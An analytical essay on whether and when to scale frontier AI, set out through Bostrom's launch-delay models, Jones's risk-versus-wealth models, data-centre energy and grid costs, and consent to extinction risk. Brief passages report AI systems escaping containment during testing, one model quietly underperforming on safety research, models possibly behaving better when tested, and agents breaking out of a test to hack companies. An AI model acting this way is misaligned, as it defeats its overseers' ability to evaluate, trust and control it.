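| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 95% | Launch once risk is down to |
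|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(The yearly fall is relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%.)

Fast progress in safety research shortens the wait because the work is soon done, but very slow progress can also shorten it because waiting achieves little. If safety research made no progress, the optimal choice in the model would be to launch immediately at any risk below 97%. The last column shows that when safety improves by 1% a year, the optimal choice is to launch with a 69% chance that everyone dies, which is why many people find the model alarming.

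Bostrom then tests how much the answer depends on other assumptions, such as the discount rate, which is how much less people value a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a decade from now counts for about three quarters as much as one now. Centuries of extra life become much less valuable, so the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9 years to 11.

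Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want the improvement sooner. In the same example, if life became 10,000 times better, the best delay would be about 9 years without discounting and 3.6 years with it. The delay never falls to zero, however much life improves, because people must survive the launch to enjoy the improvement.

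Many people also value the next ten years of life more than ten years a millennium from now, for reasons other than impatience. Few would accept a coin flip that could double their remaining life or end it. Bostrom uses a health economics estimate of how quickly extra years lose value. That adjustment alone lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, because 1,400 years of life is so much more than 40.

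Bostrom's most detailed models divide the time before launch into two phases. In the first, no one has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match human abilities across the board. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems, and they make moderate progress. In the second phase, developers have AGI but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom assumes they make very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about a year after that, followed by a long slowdown.

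Under these assumptions, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after AGI arrives, and the best pause at that point often lasts from a few months to a few years. In many scenarios, speeding up development before AGI also helps, because that period then comes sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For training compute, this suggests scaling up until AGI is within reach, then pausing before the largest scale-up or a general release.

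The advice depends on the system being safe to study. In these models the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but OpenAI's AI systems have already escaped containment during both testing and training. If AGI could escape while researchers were examining it, the pause would come after some of the danger. How much the system would help is also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on tasks that looked like safety research. But researchers have learned much of what they know about misbehaviour from the most capable models, which supports Bostrom's assumption that having the real system helps.

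He also considers a version with safety tests. Nobody knows the initial risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%, and a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a very risky system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because developers can launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures. But a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would pass too often, and developers would launch too early.

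The best date also depends on how long people would otherwise live. If medicine were going to cut deaths from ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks a wait of 50 years might make sense, since no more people would die during it than would die now in a wait of less than ten years. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter.

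The best launch date also differs between people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would do best with a launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years. Poor people also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off, as many moral theories do, favours an earlier launch.

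### Do people want only longer lives?

A person who wants to live for centuries may also want humanity to continue after her death. Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation covers the well-being of living people but ignores most of their preferences, including Häggström's own concern for future generations. He thinks most people, offered a thousand years of life at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would find the offer absurd. That is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as assuming that everyone wants the longest expected life at any risk.

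Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those alive now. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, and the grandson might want an earlier one for hers. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. When critics raised the point, Bostrom agreed that people care about other things and said he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethical view. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is a good defence of the exercise, but it also means we cannot infer from the 97% figure what existing people would choose.

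His own formula shows how much a modest concern for the future would matter. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes after about 9 years, when the risk is 32% and people can expect 774 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

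Another objection draws on Bostrom's footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. It would justify killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, which most people would consider monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the 3% could rebuild.

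Bostrom replied that the simple model can be used only to tell when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. It leaves out how years of life are distributed, among other things, and his later models add some of what is missing. He also said that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The killings would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes.

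The first reply is correct, and Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But the objection also applies to the later models, at lower levels of risk. In the example above, a launch with a 32% risk counts the same in the model as killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer that launched a system with that risk would be acting, not merely allowing something to happen.

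### Future generations

Bostrom is also known for the opposite argument, that reducing extinction risk can justify a very long delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers the delay in settling space. Even on his most conservative estimate, each second loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a small share of the future. If a good future would last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce the risk by a single point.

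Suppose a ten-year delay would eliminate a 20% risk of extinction. The impersonal view strongly favors waiting, but the person-affecting view can favor launching now. In Bostrom's 2026 person-affecting model, launching now would give living people an expected 1,120 years, while waiting would give them 1,099 because about a fifth of them would die before the launch.

The two papers are consistent, since the 2003 paper already said that a person-affecting view gives speed more weight. They show that people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about whether to wait. The impersonal view puts so much value at stake that it can dominate the decision even for someone who thinks it is probably wrong. Tiny probabilities of vast harm can dominate decisions in the same way.

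Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, denies that the impersonal view supports delay. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that an asteroid could end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humans might settle the galaxy. If their lives were as valuable as human ones, the future's value would not be lost. Barnett therefore thinks that people who use Bostrom's 2003 argument against AI are relying on a preference for their own species. The 2003 paper's definition of existential risk gives him some support, because it refers to the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI.

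Barnett accepts that the argument for delay would work if AIs were not conscious, if they caused great suffering, or if they were less likely than humans to create a good future, but he says people rarely give evidence for these claims. A commenter replied that nobody should assume human and AI civilisations are equally valuable when it is unclear whether AIs matter morally. Barnett answered that the uncertainty runs in both directions, because an AI civilisation might also be better than a human one.

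But uncertainty alone does not restore the case for speed. If an AI civilisation had an expected value even 0.01% lower than a human one, reducing the risk of replacement by a percentage point would be worth a delay of about 1,000 years. If its expected value were 0.01% higher, the same reasoning would favour replacement. The stakes are so large that even a slight difference in value decides the answer, and nobody knows enough about future AI minds to say which civilisation would be more valuable. Many people will also think it matters who inherits the universe.

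Barnett regards the death of everyone now alive as a terrible outcome. He thinks the real choice is between that risk and the medical benefits for living people, so his argument again rests on the person-affecting view. For these people, he considers acceleration sensible if the risk of extinction is relatively low, such as below 15%, and delay rational if it is above about 50%. Posting online as MatthewJBar, he acknowledges that his case depends largely on the risk being low.

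### How much is extra wealth worth?

AI might also make people much richer. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published as the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much existential risk this could justify. The answer depends mainly on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

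In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. The growth rate is deliberately generous, and he says he made up the risk figure for illustration. A typical American consumes about $40,000 a year, and estimates of what people will pay to avoid small risks of death put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times as much. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar, so they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

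When γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years before stopping, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, at 1.57 times their original consumption and a total risk of about 4%. If each year of AI carried a 2% risk instead, they should not use it at all, even when γ is 1.

The drop is sharp because, when γ is above 1, money can improve life only up to a limit. With γ at 2 and Jones's other figures, a year of life with infinite wealth would be only a sixth better than a typical American year today. It would make little sense to accept a high risk of death for so small an improvement.

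Jones's second model treats the risk as a single gamble and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
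| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite wealth. Longer life by itself would justify a 25% risk of extinction in this model, and wealth adds only a few percentage points. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the gain from longer life does not shrink as people get richer. Like Bostrom's, his model supports large risks mainly if AI would greatly extend life. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but no revolution in medicine should accept only a few per cent risk, unless γ is close to 1.

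In this model, the effect of caring more about the future depends on whether AI extends life. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not extend life, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% in one of Jones's examples with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too and the population would be larger.

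Jones and Bostrom's 2003 paper seem to disagree because they compare different choices. Jones compares using AI now with never using it, which would deny longer lives to every future generation, while Bostrom compared starting earlier with starting later. If people could wait 20 years for safer AI, later generations would still get nearly all the benefits, and the case for taking a 91% risk would disappear. Jones notes that he leaves out safety research and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. He also notes that he treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and that people who consider extinction worse should accept less risk.

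### Taking a small risk again and again

Without such models, people can simply state the risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this probability his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge.

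Some readers mistook this figure for his estimate of the danger. He did give a similar figure, about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

A 2% risk of killing all 8 billion people means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, does a similar calculation for a risk of one in a million and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for a single product. He does not think such calculations settle the matter when the probability is tiny. But he puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages, and he argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

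He compares a company releasing a new model to a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would lose only those five minutes by refusing, whereas Bostrom's heart patient will die without the operation. Which comparison is better depends on the alternative to going ahead. A permanent ban on superintelligence would resemble refusing surgery for good. For most people, waiting a few months for better safeguards is more like waiting for the bridge, though tens of thousands of people die every few hours, and getting superintelligence sooner might save some of them. The passengers and the patient can also decide for themselves, unlike most people affected by AI.

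Häggström mainly warns that developers and their competitors would apply the Faust parameter to each release separately, a weakness it shares with the precautionary threshold that Vredenburgh discusses. If 35 independent releases each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^35, or 51%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

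The risks of different model releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods will inevitably cause a catastrophe once models reach a given level of ability, and no danger otherwise. Then 35 releases at that level would carry a total risk of about 2%, because the first would reveal whether the methods were fatal. But new models are more capable than old ones, so surviving the early releases is only weak evidence that later ones are safe, and the risk of each release may grow.

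The comparison with surgery is also weaker when a developer trains a series of larger models. Bostrom's patient has one operation and, if it succeeds, receives the whole benefit. The developer takes a new risk with each model, and most of the models will bring far less than 1,400 years of life. Each training run should therefore be judged by the risk and benefit it adds. A run that would produce a somewhat better coding assistant could justify only a tiny risk of extinction, even if a cure for ageing would justify a large one.

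## What does larger compute cost people now, and does that change the argument?

Data centres already use a lot of electricity and water, add to global warming and raise the bills of some people who may never use AI. A single frontier training run causes only a small part of this, and its developer could easily pay for the damage. These harms are a good reason to change who pays and where the power comes from, but a weak reason to stop training larger models. Some AI ethics researchers think that talk of extinction draws attention away from such harms, though the little evidence available suggests otherwise.

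### Electricity, emissions and water

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026). That was between 1.5% and 1.7% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. In November the agency projected that all data centres would use 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI facilities causing about 75% of the increase, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

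The same outlook expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Common Dreams' *Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to Rise by 70% by 2030* reports that American data centres will then get about 60% of their electricity from gas, and Chinese ones about half from coal, while those in the European Union will get about 70% from renewables. So the same training run could do much more climate damage in one place than in another. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of all emissions from electricity generation.

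Most of AI's energy now goes to serving users rather than training, according to the IEA, but companies have not published a breakdown. Ordinary chatbot answers can't account for much of it. Even 10 billion queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use only 3.65 TWh a year. The rest must go to heavier work such as training, generating video and running agents, some of which takes thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

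The hardware allows a rough estimate of the electricity used in training. The example in the first section used 100,000 H100 chips for five weeks. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run uses about 0.12 TWh. By the same method, the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used about 0.5 TWh, or 0.1% of what all data centres used in 2025. Generating that much electricity from gas would release roughly 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Experiments and failed runs would add to these figures, perhaps several times over.

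Training's small share of the total may grow. The efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 30 to 40% a year, much more slowly than training compute has grown. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would use about 50 times as much electricity after three years. That would be 25 TWh, or 2.5% of the agency's projection for all data centres in 2030.

Many data centres also cool their chips by evaporating water, and each litre carries away about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat. A run that used 0.5 TWh and was cooled only this way would evaporate about 700 million litres, or nearly 300 Olympic swimming pools. Closed cooling systems need far less water but often more electricity, which many power stations use water to generate. Location matters more than the total, because an amount that is trivial beside a large river could cause a shortage in a dry town.

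### Who pays for the grid?

Data centres cluster, and in some places they use 20 to 30% of the electricity. The clearest evidence of what this costs other people comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 American states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions, usually years in advance, to pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for the following year, then hit a federally approved cap in each of the next three auctions. These figures come from Boston 25 News' *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*, an article written by an energy supplier.

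Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Much of this money pays for demand that does not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centres in the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of that was for unfinished data centres.

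From January to July 2026, these charges added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price, or 9% of the total, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. This estimate excludes any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or the cost of new power lines.

The effect is smaller elsewhere. Boston 25 News cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that data centres have raised American wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average, which would add roughly half as much to retail bills. The IEA found only a weak relationship between growth in demand and retail prices across US states and several other countries from 2019 to 2024. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new data centre can even lower other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs. PJM had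 little spare capacity and long delays in connecting new power stations.

These costs can fall on people who get little in return, as in Maryland. The state's official consumer advocate, David Lapp, objects that "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland". In May 2026 his office complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that PJM's rules charge Marylanders for power lines built for data centres. The office estimates that this will add about $1.6 billion to bills over ten years, the newsletter writer Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

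In November, Lapp's office and advocates from four other states asked FERC to postpone PJM's next auction, due to open on 9 December, until PJM removed data centres from its demand forecast or FERC ruled on their complaint. The market monitor had warned that the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused. Phillips's *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* reports that the board argued that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable, and that the price cap already protected customers. The reliability concern is serious, since PJM's July auction fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed, but a shortage does not justify making Maryland's households pay for it.

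The federal Energy Department agrees with the advocates on that principle. It told FERC that large users, "not American households", must pay for the power their projects need, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*

The companies that own or rent the data centres gain the most, along with people who use their AI, wherever they live. A Maryland household may use it too, but its electricity bill does not depend on how much AI it uses. Climate damage spreads even further, and the IEA notes that 60% of the world's people live in countries that together have only 9% of data centre capacity.

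Developers could afford to cover these costs. The electricity for a 0.5 TWh run would cost $58 million at PJM's average wholesale price for the first seven months of 2026, about $117 per megawatt-hour. A charge of $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide would add $40 million. The total is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Making developers pay in full would be fairer to households, but it would hardly discourage larger runs.

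Local opposition could slow scaling more than higher charges would, because it can stop a company from building a data centre at all. Opposition and other local obstacles blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by the IEA.

### Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers quarrel

AI ethics and AI safety both study how AI affects society, but they concentrate on different harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes AI ethics as mostly concerned with problems with present technology, including bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. AI safety mostly concerns AI that could compete with humanity for control. Many people work on both, and Häggström says the difference is mainly one of emphasis. Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other",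 which Häggström considers exaggerated but partly true.

Some ethics researchers reject extinction risk from AI outright. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, who called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". He complains that such critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it, and that their explanations tend to be weak. That is too sweeping, because some critics give substantial reasons. Richards and colleagues, for example, argue that AI would depend on people for chips and electricity.

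*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) makes a more moderate objection. It takes existential risk seriously but argues that people should consider it alongside other dangers and present injustices. It notes that AI companies have a financial interest in leading the ethical debate. It also criticises longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, because it could justify neglecting poor people today for the sake of people who may never exist. The paper argues that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who would otherwise have been born would not be wronged, because they would never exist.

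This last argument has limited force, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Companies do have a conflict of interest, but it could bias them in either direction, and it doesn't explain why many academics who don't work for them are worried.

Critics also question the evidence behind the warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some papers assumed that dangerous AI would be conscious, and few considered the infrastructure or politics that such an AI would depend on. The reviewers conclude that this speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. Their criticism of those papers may well be fair, but they excluded blogs, books and other work without peer review, where they acknowledge much of the debate takes place. They also searched for papers in September 2024,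 well before AI agents broke out of a test and hacked real companies.

Safety researchers usually accept that present harms matter but think a catastrophe would be far worse. Geoffrey Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but said people urgently need to confront those too.

A rough comparison of deaths shows how much this depends on the probability of catastrophe. If every 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide eventually causes one death, emissions from the largest known training run would cause about 50 deaths, the same expected number as a 1 in 160 million chance of human extinction. Almost anyone who takes extinction risk seriously would put the chance of extinction from a much larger run higher than that.

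Counting all data centres narrows the gap. On the same assumption, their emissions in 2035 would cause nearly 90,000 deaths. The LEAP panel's forecast of a 2% chance by 2050 that AI kills over 10% of people is equivalent to about 640,000 expected deaths a year, or seven times as many. But someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a million per year would expect only 8,000 deaths a year from it, and should worry more about the emissions.

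Counting deaths leaves out harms such as discrimination and surveillance. It also leaves out who is harmed, which is central to the ethics researchers' case. Jecker and colleagues want the move to an AI-centred society to be fair to groups that have long been disadvantaged, and a small expected death toll doesn't show that it would be. The next hour or dollar may also do more good on a smaller problem, because lawmakers know how to change an electricity tariff and nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe.

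### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The charge that AI safety distracts from AI ethics assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed, so more for one means less for the other. Häggström points out that warnings about AI could increase the total. If newspapers published 100 articles about AI's dangers and the number on safety rose from 20 to 40, the number on ethics would fall from 80 to 60. But if the warnings led newspapers to publish 150 articles, there could be 40 on safety and 110 on ethics.

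Häggström cites two preliminary studies, both from 2023. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after that spring's open letters on catastrophic risk, and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. In Friedrich's experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with AI ethics problems.

Neither result settles the question. Public interest in all aspects of AI was growing rapidly in 2023, so AI ethics might have gained even more without the warnings. Friedrich's participants could fully support both causes, unlike a legislature with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget.

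The evidence for distraction is weaker. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who say that bills such as California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for advanced models, steered American debate towards speculative threats. That shows the warnings influenced politics, but not that they caused a bill on present harms to fail. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, accepts that longtermism means directing some resources away from present problems such as global poverty. Those causes would lose resources if donors followed the advice, but this doesn't show that AI ethics loses money or attention.

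Häggström also found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. He says his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, so someone with different loyalties needs to check his impression.

### Remedies the two groups could share

A data centre that ran entirely on new wind and nuclear power would resolve the emissions objection, but developers could still use it to train a model that nobody can control. Other remedies also affect emissions and control differently.

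| Remedy | Present costs | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Lower emissions | No direct effect |
| Data centres pay their full grid costs | Lower bills for other customers | Hardly any effect |
| More efficient chips | Less electricity per operation | Possibly higher, because larger runs become cheaper |
| A cap on the largest training runs | Little change while serving users takes most of the electricity | Possibly lower |
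| A halt to new data centres | Less growth in local costs and emissions | Possibly lower, if it limits training |

A halt to construction is the most obvious policy for both groups to support, but they would want different conditions for ending it. People worried about bills and emissions could accept a new data centre if it covered its own costs and used clean power. Those worried about extinction would want to know whether it would train frontier models, and might accept a coal-powered one if it were used only for something like film recommendations.

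Disclosure could be a more lasting common cause. The IEA wants companies to disclose more about their energy use, including how they will divide new capacity between training and other work, so that planners can predict demand. The same figures would help outsiders estimate how large the next training runs will be. Independent audits and legal liability could also serve both groups, if the law covered discrimination and pollution as well as catastrophe.

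## May a company take this risk on everyone's behalf?

Audits and liability can hold a developer accountable for discrimination or pollution, but they can do little about extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim. Developers would need permission before taking that risk, and hardly any of the people who would die if a frontier model went badly wrong have given it. This objection to scaling applies even if the expected outcome is good. Developers usually answer that somebody else would build the same systems with less care. That could be a good answer, but the evidence for the factual claims behind it is uneven.

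### Imposing a risk of death

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon may be right that an operation would probably give a patient ten more years. But if she operates without asking him, she wrongs him even if he recovers, because it was his life she risked.

The leaders of the AI companies can't claim they thought the risk was negligible. Häggström points out that Dario Amodei has estimated the risk at 10 to 25%, and that Sam Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023.

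Not every risk requires consent. Anyone who drives to work slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that such risks are acceptable when they belong to a fair system that benefits the people exposed to them. Pedestrians also take buses and receive deliveries, so they benefit from traffic and impose similar risks on others. Frontier AI does not fit this description well. A few companies decide on the training runs and collect much of the profit, while a farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot imposes no comparable risk on them.

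So the argument from consent applies only to serious risks, which means the probability still matters to some extent. A training run with a one in a trillion chance of killing everyone would be more like driving to work, which exposes other people to a small risk without their consent. But the argument doesn't require anyone to choose between 2% and 20%, since either would be far too much to impose on a stranger without asking.

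Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as a cancer patient whom a better AI might have saved. If only outcomes mattered, her death would count as much as one that AI caused. Most people think endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue someone else, which is why a surgeon may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor to save another patient. This distinction counts against a company that goes ahead. It gives less support to a government ban, because a ban would stop other people from attempting the rescue.

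### A veto for everyone, or consent for no one

Hansson (2006) considered whether informed consent could extend from medicine to large engineering projects and found a dilemma, which Häggström applies to AI. If everyone affected can refuse, a single refusal stops the project. Even if each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that everyone would agree is about 0.03%. No dam or railway could meet that standard. But if some people can't refuse, Hansson thinks the procedure shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

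Häggström concludes that the medical idea doesn't suit projects on this scale, but argues that the companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole before they proceed. They would need it even if nobody died, because success would upend the labour market and transform the rest of society. He thinks this consent would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. Writing in 2025, he saw neither such campaigns nor such voters.

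This answer to the dilemma is sensible but incomplete. People on the losing side of a vote would still bear the risk, which was Hansson's complaint. Voters accept that for roads and power stations partly because a later government can reverse a bad decision. No government could reverse extinction, so a bare majority seems too low a threshold. An American election could bind the companies that matter most, but it would leave out most of the people at risk, since about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States.

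Developers can reply that elected governments could stop them and have chosen not to. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government's refusal to act leaves scaling legal, but it is weak evidence of public consent if few people were thinking about extinction when they voted.

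### The Trinity precedent

Experts have risked everyone's life at least once before. Before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether it could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, calculated that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions could replace it, so the reaction would die out. But they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

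Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The report judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and OpenAI released it even though the report also said that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

The parallel is looser than it first appears. The physicists' report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so the people in charge could not have ignored its final sentence when they went ahead. The physicists could also use known physical laws to show that the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a much more capable AI model, which makes going ahead harder to defend. AI developers also lack the Manhattan Project's excuse for not asking the public. A public debate in 1945 would have revealed the bomb to the enemy, whereas AI companies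 discuss the risk of extinction in interviews.

### What people say when pollsters ask

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed turning the demand for collective consent into policy. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Unlike the institute's 2023 letter, the statement didn't specify a number of months or mention an existing model. It also didn't explain how to measure consensus or buy-in.

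At about the same time, the institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. The 64% therefore includes people who would allow superhuman AI once they had that proof. Only 5% favoured the current course of fast, unregulated development.

Häggström cites two earlier polls as signs that a "silent majority" in the West favors slowing AI development. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of Americans agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of British adults for the campaign group Control AI, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

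All three sponsors campaign for tighter limits, and few people would object to a phrase like "proven safe". People might answer differently if a question mentioned that limits could delay cures. Still, three differently worded questions produced majorities of similar size, and none of the results suggests that the public has agreed to the risk. Using a chatbot doesn't show agreement either, any more than buying petrol shows that a driver accepts climate change on everyone else's behalf.

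### "Someone else will build it"

The argument from consent applies to a company that adds to the danger, but not to one that reduces it, since people have good reason to welcome someone who makes them safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims roughly that Anthropic reduces the danger. Many organisations can build powerful AI, and he thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on how they do it. In his view, Anthropic can build carefully and stay near the front, and so make the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

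Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company is first to build superintelligence and 30% if another company is. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has a one in three chance of being first, the risk falls to 25%. But its presence may speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work. If that raises the 15% and 30% figures by five percentage points each, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if the company had stayed out.

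The defence therefore holds only if rivals could replace a company that left, the company behaves better than they would, and any good influence it has on rivals and laws outweighs the effect of speeding those rivals up.

**Would others replace a company that stopped?** WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that each American developer is usually at most a few months ahead of the next, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If so, one company's departure would delay a given capability by months. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, citing what would happen if one developer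 paused while others carried on.

This supports the claim that one company's departure would change little, but not the same claim about the leaders together. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier so thoroughly that the others will struggle to catch up. The companies behind them also learn from what they release, so if both stopped, the delay could be much longer than if only one did.

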